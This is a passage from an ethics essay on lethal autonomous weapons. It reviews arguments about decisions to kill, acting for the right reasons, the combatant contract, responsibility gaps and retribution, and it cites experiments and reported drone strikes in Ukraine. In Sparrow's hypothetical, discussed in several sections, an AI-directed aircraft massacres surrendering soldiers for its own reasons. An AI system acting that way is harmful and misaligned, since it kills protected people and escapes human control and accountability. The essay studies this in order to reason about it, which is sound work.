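Sparrow looks for a position in between, in which a machine might have enough agency, or a good enough imitation of it, to interrupt the officer's intention without being a moral agent itself. He observes that the more advocates praise a weapon for making complex decisions unaided, the harder it is to believe that it connects killer and killed directly enough. This fits his definition of an autonomous weapon, which requires some uncertainty about whom it will attack, and why, even when it works perfectly. However, he grants that some weapons then in early development seemed to have no agency, and so arguably just transmitted their commanders' intentions. To object to those weapons, he falls back on social conventions about what counts as disrespect.

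Comparing three ways of handing over a killing makes the in-between position look better. An officer who orders a platoon to clear a trench does not choose who dies there, but each soldier makes further choices and can relate to the enemy in front of him. An officer who fires a missile at the trench has no such soldiers, but there is nothing left to choose once she has chosen the place. When an officer sends an autonomous weapon, many choices remain and no person makes them. This seems new, at least in degree, and the phrase "no one who decides" fits it better than it fits a missile.

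Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a reply also titled *Robots and Respect*, call the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones "illusory" and conclude that it cannot support a moral difference. They also suggest that if an army could permissibly send soldiers, sending autonomous weapons instead would be consistent with respect when the army expected the weapons to kill fewer civilians. This suggestion resembles Kahn's argument about civilians and, like his, does not apply to the strike on the commander.

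Even if firing a missile leaves nothing more to decide, its victims don't obviously fare better in Nagel's terms, since they, like the soldiers under the bomb, die only because of where they are. Sparrow can say that the missile officer made the whole decision herself, while the drone's officer left part of it unmade. That is a real difference between the two officers, but it is less clearly a difference in what happened to the victims.

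Sparrow has since returned to the subject in *Robots and Respect Revisited*, but the subtitle now refers to "Autonomous Military Operations" instead of autonomous weapon systems. The essay seems to be part of a series that Ethics & International Affairs (2026) commissioned for its fortieth volume, in which scholars who wrote its most cited articles look back at their earlier work. The wider subject matters for the 2016 dilemma. If software plans a whole operation, including when to attack and with what, the commander who approves the plan may have decided very little about any particular death. It is then less natural to call the software a tool she used to kill someone.

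### How much the officer decided

Whether anyone decided to kill the man in the drone strike depends on what the officer told the software to look for. If she loaded his photograph and told the drone to find him, she decided to kill him, and the software only tracked him. If she told it to attack armed men in a certain valley, she decided that such men should die but made no decision about him in particular. If she told it to attack anyone it classified as hostile, and it had learned from earlier strikes whom to classify that way, she did not even decide what kind of man to target.

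The same man dies in each version of the story. If people object because nobody decided to kill him, they should object least when the officer loads his photograph and most when the software supplies the category. A general dislike of armed robots would not produce this pattern. An experiment could test for the pattern by changing one sentence.

Recent strikes in Ukraine show how hard it can be to say that no one decided to kill. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier in which ten drones killed at least two combatants, probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets, but he also said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Whoever launched the drones did not pick out the two men, but chose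 the area and expected the drones to destroy everything in it, which is close to the decision a bomber crew makes.

The other case is a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) recounts that the Russians had trained drones to find fuel canisters and sent them towards a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three civilians who were running for shelter, killing Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Moffett calls this the first reported use of such weapons against civilians.

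In Jacobin's interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow doubted that the drone was fully autonomous, because a human had decided to attack gas cylinders and chosen which service station to send the drone towards. From the victims' side, how much the drone chose hardly matters, because no person had chosen to kill those three people and the software had not selected them either.

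### Why would removing the intention make a killing worse?

The argument from the missing decision also conflicts with people's usual view that a harm is worse when somebody meant it. Courts punish murder more severely than manslaughter, although the victim dies in both cases. Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, found that people even overestimated the damage when they thought someone had caused it on purpose.

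Intention can also change how much a harm hurts. For *The Sting of Intentional Pain* (2008), the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner gave electric shocks to volunteers who believed that a partner was choosing their next task. Some saw that the partner had chosen the shock. Others saw that the partner had chosen a harmless task, but that they would get the shock anyway. The shocks were equally strong, but the volunteers rated them as more painful when they thought the partner had intended them. Unintended shocks also hurt less with repetition, while intended ones went on hurting.

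On this pattern, the program's strike should seem less bad than the pilot's, because the pilot meant to kill that particular man and the program had no intentions. Yet people with the intuition think the program's strike is worse.

The shock experiment is less of a threat to Sparrow's argument than it may seem. The partner in Gray and Wegner's experiment apparently wanted to hurt a stranger for no good reason, whereas the pilot may bear the commander no ill will. The commander also dies without knowing who or what selected him, so he cannot feel the difference. The experiment does support the general point that people care about the mind behind a harm, which Sparrow would accept.

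A better reply is that someone still intended to kill. Imagine a man who leaves a poisoned bottle of wine on a park bench. He doesn't know who will drink it, but he means somebody to die, and hardly anyone would think better of him than of a poisoner who chose his victim. In the same way, the officer who activated the drone's software meant it to kill people, and her army bought it for that purpose, although nobody decided that the man it killed should be one of them.

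That explains why the strike should not seem *milder* than the pilot's. It should seem worse because, with the autonomous weapon, no one has judged that the justification for killing applies to this man. The pilot's intention makes the death a deliberate killing, which is a reason to judge it more harshly, but his decision also contains whatever justification he has, since he fired at the commander on the ground that the commander was planning attacks. Someone who kills by accident needs an excuse, such as having taken proper care, but a deliberate killing needs a justification. The killing with the autonomous weapon is still deliberate, so it needs a justification too.

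So the puzzle has a solution, but only on the disputed premise that somebody must have had in mind the facts that justified killing the commander, and acted on them. That premise is about acting for the right reasons more than about intention. The commander was in fact planning attacks, and the description in the software may have been a good one, so if it is enough that the facts justified killing him, nothing was missing.

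### Accident, storm and bureaucracy

Nobody would say that a sailor who drowns in a storm has suffered an extra wrong because no one decided to kill him, and his family might find it much harder to learn that someone had. If the absence of a decision were bad in itself, a death in a storm would be worse than a murder. The program's strike differs from a storm because people built the weapon, sent it and wanted it to kill.

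Accidents come a little closer, because someone may have been careless. The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia were partly accidental, since the drone killed people it was not looking for. But the Russians had sent it to blow up fuel near a petrol station, so the deaths were at best an accident during a deliberate attack, and Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime. The commander's death was not an accident, because the weapon did exactly what the officer wanted.

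Bureaucracy is the closest comparison. In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt described it as "rule by Nobody", an intricate system of offices in which people have no one to argue with and no one answers for what happens to them. She considered it the most tyrannical kind of rule. Suppose that one office in a wartime ministry defines which enemies the army should kill, a second collects records, a third matches the records to the definition, and an official signs the resulting list without reading the names. The army then kills a man on the list. Everyone involved knew that the work would end in killing, and the man was listed because of facts about him, but no one considered whether he should die.

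The program's strike has the same structure. Both deaths are deliberate, a rule is applied to the victim as an individual, and no one makes the judgment that the rule implies. The bomb, by contrast, kills whoever is there without sorting them. This difference would explain why a program that checks its target could disturb people more than a bomb that does not. But any of the ministry's clerks could have opened the man's file, noticed a mistake or had a doubt, and said something, whereas no one can do that once the drone is out of contact.

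However, Arendt was describing offices full of people, and the comparison also fits many killings in which a human fires the weapon. Suppose the pilot at the console has orders to fire at any man who matches the description, and he does so without further thought. He sees the commander and could refuse. But like the official who signed the list, he has not judged that this man should die. If people are disturbed because no one made that judgment, this pilot should disturb them nearly as much as the program does.

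## Must whoever decides to kill act for the right reasons?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argued that killing a target is justified only if the facts about him justify it and whoever makes the decision acts on those facts. They thought the widespread aversion to autonomous weapons was sound but poorly defended, because most of the usual objections were contingent and many applied equally to driverless cars, which few people wanted to ban. They proposed two other objections: that moral judgment cannot be reduced to rules a machine could follow, and that a machine does not act for reasons at all, even if it always chooses correctly.

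### Moral judgment and rules

Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots?*, sets out the objection about rules roughly as follows:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if someone can codify moral judgment, that is, write it out as a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgment.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

The philosopher John McDowell wrote in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically would seem wrong in some cases, however carefully the code was written. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgment depends on general principles at all. Even philosophers who believe in principles often accept that applying them takes judgment. The law of war, for example, forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians in relation to the military advantage, but no formula converts dead civilians and captured bridges into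 a common unit. If McDowell and Dancy are right, their point applies to every future machine as well, which is why Purves and colleagues count the objection as non-contingent.

The objection may not apply to the strike on the commander. Judgment matters most in hard cases, and this was an easy one that the program got right. A follower of McDowell could answer that recognising an easy case takes judgment. The pilot would have noticed if the man had been carrying a sick child, whereas the program may have been right only because nothing unusual happened.

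The weaker premise is that a machine needs a complete list of principles. Danaher pointed out that in machine learning, programmers supply rules for learning from examples, not moral rules, and the machine works out its own principles from many cases. He was reluctant to predict what such machines could never do.

His caution was sensible. Large language models learn mostly from text, and they discuss moral problems that no explicit rule covers. Developers write principles for them, but in ordinary language that leaves much to interpretation. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate moral advice from OpenAI's model GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. The raters found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

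High ratings do not prove that the advice was good, and advising a newspaper reader is very different from choosing a target. A small drone may also run simpler software that applies a fixed description. But a system without a complete rulebook can respond sensibly to new moral cases, so even if McDowell is right about morality, a machine might still choose well.

Someone could insist that such a system only imitates judgment. Purves and colleagues left open what real judgment requires, mentioning consciousness and practical wisdom among the possibilities. But if a machine cannot judge because it isn't conscious, it no longer matters whether anyone can codify morality.

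### Killing for no reason

The other objection grants that the machine chooses correctly every time:

1. Whoever decides to kill a person in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires.
3. An autonomous weapon has no mental states.
4. So an autonomous weapon cannot act for the right reasons.
5. So it is wrong to leave the decision to kill a person to an autonomous weapon.

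The drone fired because the commander matched a description, but on this view that was not the drone's reason for firing, because the drone had no beliefs or desires. Rust can likewise be the reason a bridge collapsed, though the bridge had no reasons of its own. Philosophers now argue about whether language models have beliefs, but a drone's recognition software is a much weaker candidate for having them.

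Purves and colleagues treat their conclusion as a strong reason against using the weapons, but one that a large enough benefit could outweigh. Danaher gives the example of a soldier who has sound moral judgment but picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a weapon that has no moral judgment but picks the wrong target only 5% of the time. Someone could prefer the weapon and still think something was wrong with using it. The strike on the commander offers no such benefit, because the pilot would have done just as well.

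To show that reasons matter, Purves and colleagues describe a racist soldier in a just war of self-defence. He kills only liable targets and obeys the laws of war, but he kills because he hates the enemy. They expect readers to feel that deploying him would be wrong, and they infer that it would be wrong because he acts for the wrong reasons. He closely resembles the cruel soldier who posed a problem for the dignity arguments, but here they use his hatred to support the case against the machine.

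A weapon has no hatred, however, so Purves and colleagues add the example of a sociopath. He is not a sadist, and he too follows the rules, perhaps because he loves following orders. But he never sees harm to others as a reason not to do something. They argue that if an army should not send him, it should not send a machine that is equally unmoved by harm. Armies already contain some sociopaths, but Purves and colleagues think failing to screen out a few is different from deploying them in large numbers as a policy.

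Simpson (2024) concludes in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* that the argument is unsound, even if machines make moral decisions just as well as humans. The argument's conclusion follows fairly well from its premises, so a critic has to deny one of them. The easiest to doubt is that a killer must have the right reasons, and Wood (2018) denies it in *Deploying Racist Soldiers*. He thinks that Purves and colleagues confuse what makes a person good with what makes an act good. On his view, reasons matter in war only because they affect what people do, so a racist soldier is a bad man, but his acts are no worse if he shoots exactly the people a decent soldier would have shot.

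This would explain the unease about the racist rather well. In the story, he is certain never to shoot a prisoner, but few people would trust a real man like him not to. The sociopath is worrying for the same reason. An autonomous weapon may fail in other ways, but it has no hatred that could lead it to shoot a prisoner.

Purves and colleagues answer that a person's reasons can be part of what he does, an argument discussed in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021). For example, a man might give Mary flowers to cheer her up, or only to make her boyfriend jealous. She gets the same flowers either way, but the first act is generous and the second is spiteful. The example also raises a problem for the objection, because if a delivery robot brought the flowers, Mary would want to know the sender's reasons and wouldn't care that the robot had none of its own.

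### Are wrong reasons worse than none?

Even if reasons matter, it does not follow that armies should send soldiers rather than autonomous weapons. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, points out that ordinary troops are likely, but not certain, to act for the right reasons. He would rather deploy a weapon that cannot act for the wrong ones. He thinks that only ideal soldiers would be preferable to the weapon if reasons were all that counted, and that the weapon might be a better choice than even those soldiers if it saved lives.

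Young's preference depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason. Suppose ten soldiers each kill one liable target, nine for the right reasons and one out of hatred. If every killing must be done for the right reasons, the soldiers have broken the rule once, and ten autonomous weapons, which kill for no reason, would have broken it ten times. To prefer the weapons, one has to think that killing out of hatred is so much worse than killing for no reason that avoiding the one hateful killing makes up for losing the nine done for the right reasons. Some people will think so, but Purves and colleagues could reasonably disagree.

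Two of them later accepted part of the criticism. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020) admit that the objection "cuts both ways", since a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, they write, a concern about motives would be a reason to welcome the machines.

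Researchers could test whether reasons are behind the intuition by telling some respondents that the pilot fired at the commander because he hated the commander's people. Anyone who objects to the program because it lacks the right reasons should object to this pilot too, and on Young's view should object to him more. If respondents still prefer the pilot, they do not object to the program because it lacks the right reasons.

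Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, tries to refute the argument with an imagined war that only machines fight. Two countries agree to settle their dispute in a zone without civilians, nobody dies, and both accept the result. Because the machines still can't act for reasons, Madock concludes that the argument implies the best war imaginable would be wrong, which is absurd. But the example doesn't refute the argument, because the argument is about decisions to kill people and the imagined war involves no such decisions.

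The argument's inventors meant it to apply specifically to weapons, but Dombrovszki doubts that it does. A driverless car may also have to choose whom to hit, and it doesn't act for reasons either. Purves and colleagues answer that people build cars for peaceful purposes and that cars rarely face such choices, but they are prepared to accept the objection to cars as well if it applies. Dombrovszki suspects that people are really hostile to autonomous weapons because of this difference in purpose, since they dislike things made for killing. That may help explain why people are harder on weapons than on cars. It does not explain why a program's decision to kill seems worse than a pilot's, because armies buy piloted drones for killing too.

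### The officer's reasons

The example of Mary's flowers suggests that it may not matter whether the drone had reasons, as long as the officer who launched it had good ones. Dombrovszki makes a similar point about the chain of command. Commanders are responsible for what their soldiers do, so it may be enough for commanders to give orders with the right intention. The officer could say that she activated the software to stop attacks on her side, and the man it killed was planning such attacks.

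However, an officer could also send the racist soldier for excellent reasons. A defender of the drone can reply that the racist, unlike the drone, adds a bad reason of his own. But the sociopath adds none either, so anyone who thinks the officer's reasons are enough has to accept sending him too, provided he keeps to the rules. That may be the right conclusion, but accepting it means giving up the judgment that Purves and colleagues relied on.

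The officer may also have had no reasons for killing the particular man who dies. If she sent the drone after him by name, she had them. But the more of the choice she left to the software, the less she could have said about why this man should die, and the stronger the objection becomes.

### A contract between combatants

Skerker and colleagues ask what permits a soldier to kill, rather than what his reasons are. Everyone starts with a right not to be killed, so they have to explain why soldiers may kill one another. They begin with a duty to support just institutions, at home and abroad, which sometimes means giving up a right so that officials can do their jobs. For example, foreign police who give a tourist a proper order do not violate her rights. Similarly, someone who enlists gives up the right not to be a target of enemy soldiers, who give up the same right in return, as long as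 both sides keep to the rules of war. Skerker and colleagues model what people take on when they become soldiers as a contract, though nobody actually signs one. Soldiers do not give up the right altogether, since that would allow anyone to kill them.

A soldier can cede this right only to someone capable of having duties. Such a person must be able to weigh moral reasons, and so must understand what a life is worth. Skerker and colleagues think people understand this because they value their own projects and know they will die. A machine has no such understanding, so a soldier cannot give it permission to target him.

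The officer cannot pass on her own permission either. A client who lets her accountant see her financial records has not agreed to let him send them to another firm, and an executive cannot let his seven-year-old daughter take over a negotiation. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon therefore violates a right that the enemy never gave up, and a soldier it wounds can reasonably resent her.

This helps explain why a capacity the killer never uses should matter to the victim, a question the dignity arguments left open. It could matter the way a police officer's authority does. A stranger who followed the same procedure and caught the same man would have no right to arrest him. The contract can therefore allow the hateful pilot to fire but not the program, because the pilot can understand what he is doing. But Skerker and colleagues exclude sadistic sociopaths, along with dogs and children,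 and it may be hard to tell a man who cannot see any value in his enemy's life from one who refuses to.

Armies may not target civilians, but the law allows some attacks that will foreseeably kill them. Skerker and colleagues extend the contract to these deaths. Civilians want their own army to be able to defend them, so they accept a proportionate risk from the enemy's army, but only from attackers who understand what the civilians are risking. On this view, if a human and a machine approved the same attack with the same expected deaths, only the machine's attack would wrong the civilians. Young children are a problem for this argument, because the duty to support just institutions applies only to people who can have duties. If the children never gave up their right, a human attacker violates it too, and the contract cannot explain why it would be worse for a machine to weigh their lives.

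The account fits volunteers best, but conscripts filled most of the armies of the two world wars. Skerker and colleagues mention a more complex argument about conscripts and set it aside. If a conscript has given up nothing, enemy soldiers have no more permission to kill him than a machine has. If he has to accept the arrangement anyway, the difference between soldiers and machines remains, but "contract" is a misleading name for the arrangement.

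The commander in the drone strike is a harder case. The contract covers irregular fighters who wear uniforms, carry their weapons openly and obey the laws of war. If he does none of this, he is not a party to it, and soldiers may kill him for some other reason, such as the attacks he is planning. The contract then gives him no more of a complaint against the program than against the pilot. But people's feelings about the strike probably don't depend on whether he was in uniform.

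Skerker and colleagues can explain why long-range missiles seem more acceptable. A missile does not choose its targets, so an officer who launches one from a submarine makes that decision himself, and he can grasp how serious it is however far away the victims are. But they concede that an unsophisticated autonomous weapon is also only a tool, so the officer is still the killer. Their objection applies to sophisticated weapons that follow the rules of war at least as well as soldiers do. Such a weapon could do this without moral understanding by making fewer mistakes of fact, such as mistaking a camera for a gun, and of execution, such as firing too late. The objection might not apply to a drone that only matches faces to a photograph, although the intuition still covers it.

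### People who have never heard of the contract

Skerker and colleagues mainly want to explain why people find the weapons grotesque, so they do not need the contract to be the correct theory of war. They suspect the aversion comes from how soldiers, and perhaps the public, understand soldiering. One of the three has spent a career working with the US military, and in his experience service personnel overwhelmingly accept that conventional enemies have the same permission to fight as they do.

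People could hold such a view without having heard of the theory, just as they can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule. But one man's experience of American soldiers is weak evidence of what the public thinks, and the opponents in the Ipsos poll presumably included many people who had never served.

If people had this contract in mind, even tacitly, they would object more when a machine kills a uniformed volunteer than when it kills a terrorist, and they would have no objection of this kind outside war. But a machine that decided which murderers to execute would probably repel many of the same people, and Pope Francis did not limit his objection to the killing of soldiers.

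Skerker and colleagues doubt that a lack of permission explains the horror. A terrorist disguised as a civilian also has no permission to kill soldiers, but they think the prospect of him killing a soldier arouses a very different emotion from the prospect of a robot hunting one down, though one of the three does not share this reaction. To explain the difference, they turn to the machine's inability to understand what a life is worth. Docherty had already made that objection on grounds of dignity, and a person can find it compelling without supposing that soldiers have agreed to anything.

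## Does the discomfort come from having no one to blame?

When a soldier bombs people who have surrendered, a court can try him. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that if an autonomous weapon did the same, there might be nobody a court could fairly try, and that this makes it wrong to send such weapons to war. His argument started much of the philosophical debate about responsibility gaps in war. If ordinary people share the concern, even vaguely, it could explain why they do not want machines deciding to kill.

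### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It may have done so because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or to avenge robots the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

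The programmers are the first people one might blame, but they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people. The weapon also learns from experience, so it can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The officer who sent the aircraft knew that something might go wrong, just as an officer who orders artillery fire knows that a shell might land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But armies value autonomous weapons for choosing targets well, and if a machine really does choose, the officer's orders influence what it does but do not determine it. Punishing her would mean punishing her for a decision she did not control.

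The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks that only something that can suffer can properly be punished, and that its suffering must matter enough for people to feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Cutting off a machine's internet access would not count as punishment in this sense. If engineers did build a machine that could suffer in this way, its army would have to care about its death as it does about a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending a machine.

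Child soldiers present a similar difficulty because they make decisions that the adults who send them do not control, but are too young to bear full responsibility. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

All this counts against the weapons only if somebody has to be responsible. Sparrow holds that an army fights justly only if someone can answer for the enemies it kills, especially civilians. An army that ignores this condition treats its enemies "like vermin" and denies their relatives the explanation they are owed, including who was responsible and why that person acted. He allows for accidents, so the condition rules out only weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. An army could meet the condition by always blaming the officer, but would then sometimes punish her unfairly. Sparrow concludes that using the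 weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer.

### Responsibility for sending the weapon

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) say the most important argument against autonomous weapons is that their killings can leave no one to blame, but they reject this argument. They agree that some killings leave nobody fully responsible. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered the British toddler James Bulger, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, no adult was to blame.

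Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and armed them. Simpson and Müller think Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the people those children killed. Even for a legitimate task, giving a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it is negligent, just like letting a learner driver take a car out alone. In the same way, they argue, the officers and politicians who deploy an autonomous weapon remain responsible for its unjust killings, however close it comes to being a moral agent.

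Kony is an easy case because he wanted innocent people dead, although Simpson and Müller doubt that this distorts the comparison. The learner driver is a better case, but lending him the car is negligent because everyone knows he cannot yet drive safely. If an army had tested a weapon for years and found it respected surrenders more reliably than soldiers did, it would be hard to call an officer negligent for using it. She would be responsible for sending it, but might not deserve punishment for what it did.

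### Fair risks

Simpson and Müller's main reply is that a weapon can be permissible even if nobody is to blame for some of the killings. They compare autonomous weapons to bridges. If a bridge collapses in rain so heavy that it comes only once in 300 years, and the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere, the deaths are nobody's fault. Likewise, a regulator could set a standard of reliability for autonomous weapons. Makers who missed the standard would be to blame for the resulting deaths, as would soldiers who used a weapon outside its limits. If everyone did their part and the weapon still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame.

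On this view, the important question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly. Simpson and Müller require the weapons to put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and to keep that risk as low as the technology allows.

Simpson and Müller adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman to show why reducing total deaths is not enough. Suppose 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 deaths. Another leaves only 11, but it makes 19 million people much safer while multiplying the risk to the remaining million by five. That seems unfair to the million. A third policy eliminates the risk for half the population and halves it for the other half, leaving 10 deaths. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble the third policy. The army's soldiers would escape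 the danger entirely, and enemy civilians would still be safer than if human soldiers had been sent.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* raises two problems with this reply. The weapons that Simpson and Müller describe, such as one that attacks only pickup trucks carrying heavy guns, are far simpler than the machine in Sparrow's case. And if acceptable risk settled the moral questions, it would settle them for human soldiers too. A well-trained battalion might meet both conditions, but if one of its soldiers massacred prisoners, people would still ask whether she deserved punishment.

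The second criticism shows that a fair distribution of risk does not answer the question of blame. But Simpson and Müller can reply that the soldier deserves punishment because she is a moral agent, and that a safer weapon is still better for the civilians when no such agent exists. The essay in The Gradient instead proposes building robots that change their behaviour when people blame or punish them. That might make punishing a robot useful, but a victim's family probably would not regard it as justice.

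### The wish to punish someone

People may want to punish someone for a harm even when no one deserves it. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap and predicts that it will occur more often as robots take over more work and cause more harm. People will look for a culprit, but the robots will lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and their makers will often have done nothing seriously wrong.

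His evidence for the wish comes from psychology and anthropology. People readily see an agent behind an event, even when there is none. Every known society punishes, and in experiments people will accept a loss to punish those who break a group's rules. The psychologists Carlsmith and Darley found that people, even some who say they favour deterrence, punish mainly according to what they think the offender deserves.

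Danaher points out that someone who believes in punishing only the guilty has no complaint if the guilty do not exist. He worries that everyone else may find a scapegoat or lose trust in the courts. After the Second World War, an American tribunal had the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita executed for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Danaher fears that a strict rule making companies answer for their robots could lead to similar injustices. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) argues that the wish for retribution cannot justify punishing anyone when there is no clear candidate for blame.

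Danaher was writing about everyday robots, not weapons, and he did not object to their use. But his idea could explain the intuition. People might foresee that an autonomous weapon will one day do something terrible, and that they will want someone punished for it but there will be nobody to punish.

### Testing Sparrow's case in three countries

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, used the case of the surrendering soldiers in an experiment. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany. After they excluded those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers of the language used, 307 remained: 103 Americans, 87 Japanese and 117 Germans.

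Kneer and Christen randomly assigned each participant to read one of two versions of a story about two countries at war. In both, a General Smith sent an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot dropped a bomb on a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. The pilot was either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

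Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong it was to drop the bomb. They then rated how causally responsible and how morally responsible the pilot was for the deaths, and did the same for the general. Kneer and Christen asked about causal responsibility separately so that people would not confuse causing the deaths with being to blame for them.

The table gives the difference between the two versions in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

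| Judgment | Which version scored higher | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the bombing | No reliable difference | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Pilot's moral responsibility | Human pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General's moral responsibility | AI pilot | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Pilot's and general's, averaged | No reliable difference | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

These participants were mostly willing to hold the AI morally responsible, though Sparrow had written that people "typically baulk" at the idea. They held it less responsible than the human pilot, but its average score was above the midpoint of the scale overall and in both the United States and Germany. In Japan, its score was not clearly different from the midpoint. Participants also held the general more responsible when he sent the AI than when he sent the human pilot, though still less responsible than they held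 that pilot. Kneer and Christen do not know why people blamed the machine. Participants may have thought it was malicious or reckless, or they may have talked about it as if it had a mind without really believing that it did.

The average for the pilot and the general stayed about the same when a machine flew the aircraft. It should have dropped if participants had felt that there was nobody to blame. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that strong intuitions require. The participants were relying on intuition without knowing the theories, so they may not have noticed any mismatch. Their answers are closer to Kiener's view in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. However, most philosophers would say that the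 participants were wrong to give some of the responsibility to the machine.

Kneer and Christen take the results to support Danaher, because people wanted to hold someone responsible in a case where, according to Sparrow, nobody could fairly be held responsible. A court that followed Sparrow would disappoint these people, but only after the trial. It is not obvious that they anticipate that disappointment when they first hear about autonomous weapons, and the lack of anyone to blame can't cause their discomfort unless they are aware of it.

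The ratings of wrongness also count against this explanation. Sparrow designed his case so that nobody would be fairly to blame, yet participants did not judge the bombing reliably worse when the machine did it. However, massacring prisoners may seem so wrong, whoever does it, that the scale leaves little room for a difference, and the experiment could have missed a small one. Kneer and Christen also asked about the bombing, not about the general's choice to let a machine decide whom to bomb, which may be what troubles people.

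They also did not ask whether punishing EMEX2 would satisfy anyone. Danaher suspects it would not. He notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished and were not content with fines for the banks. Someone might therefore give the machine a high score for responsibility and still feel there was no one to punish.

### Killings that need no culprit

The strike on the commander raises a more basic problem for this explanation, because it was not a war crime. People who accept the strike do not look for someone to blame when the pilot kills him, so it would be strange if the lack of such a person bothered them when the program kills him instead.

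The Gradient's essay discusses an argument by the philosopher Stephen Kershnar that helps separate the wish to punish from other concerns. A woman about to die of natural causes may still use force to defend other people, even though nobody will be able to punish her if she makes a mistake. Similarly, if the pilot had a fatal heart attack just after firing at the commander, no court could try him, but few people would think the strike was any worse. The essay objects to Kershnar that a dead person can still deserve blame. That is a good answer when the killing was wrong, but this pilot deserved no blame to begin with.

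Sparrow could reply that his principle is about more than blame. He thinks, much as Heyns did, that someone must answer for every enemy death, lawful or not. A person who has done nothing wrong can still answer for a killing by accepting that it was her decision and giving her reasons.

But the officer who activated the drone's software can do this. She sent the drone to kill people who fitted a description, and it killed a man who did. Sparrow likened the autonomous weapons of 2007 to artillery, for which the officer who gives the order is responsible. A drone that only matches people to a description is much closer to those weapons than to the vengeful machine in his example. If she left the choice of victim to the software, she may be unable to explain why this man died and not another, but that is again the complaint that no one decided to kill him, and finding an officer willing to stand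 trial would not answer it.

Missing blame could still matter indirectly. People who hear about the commander may be thinking of the next strike, in which the same software kills a child and the army says nobody could have known. They would then object to a policy of using the weapons, and the lawful strike would trouble them because it is part of that policy. This is plausible, and many opponents in the Ipsos poll did choose lack of accountability as a concern. But an army could meet this objection by making an officer answer for whatever went wrong. When researchers named an accountable officer in an experiment, support for the autonomous strike did not rise.

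Another problem with this explanation is that it should also apply to driverless cars, which can kill people without anyone being to blame. Danaher had such machines in mind when he described the retribution gap. People worry about who will pay for the accidents, but few say that the cars cross a moral line. If missing blame is the source of the intuition about weapons, something else has to explain why driverless cars cause so much less horror.

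Simpson and Müller treat the horror of being killed by a robot as a separate objection that would remain even if the risks were fair. They compare it to an aversion to taxes that makes some shoppers prefer to pay more for a product if none of the money goes to the government. They suggest that many people might likewise accept a higher risk of being killed by a human to avoid a lower risk of being killed by a robot.

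## How much of it is dread of machines that seem unpredictable or uncanny?

The horror that Simpson and Müller set apart may be a form of fear. People fear some hazards much more than the likely number of deaths would explain, and psychologists have studied why since the 1970s. If autonomous weapons have the qualities that make a hazard frightening, people may recoil from them first and find moral reasons afterwards.

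### Dread and the unknown

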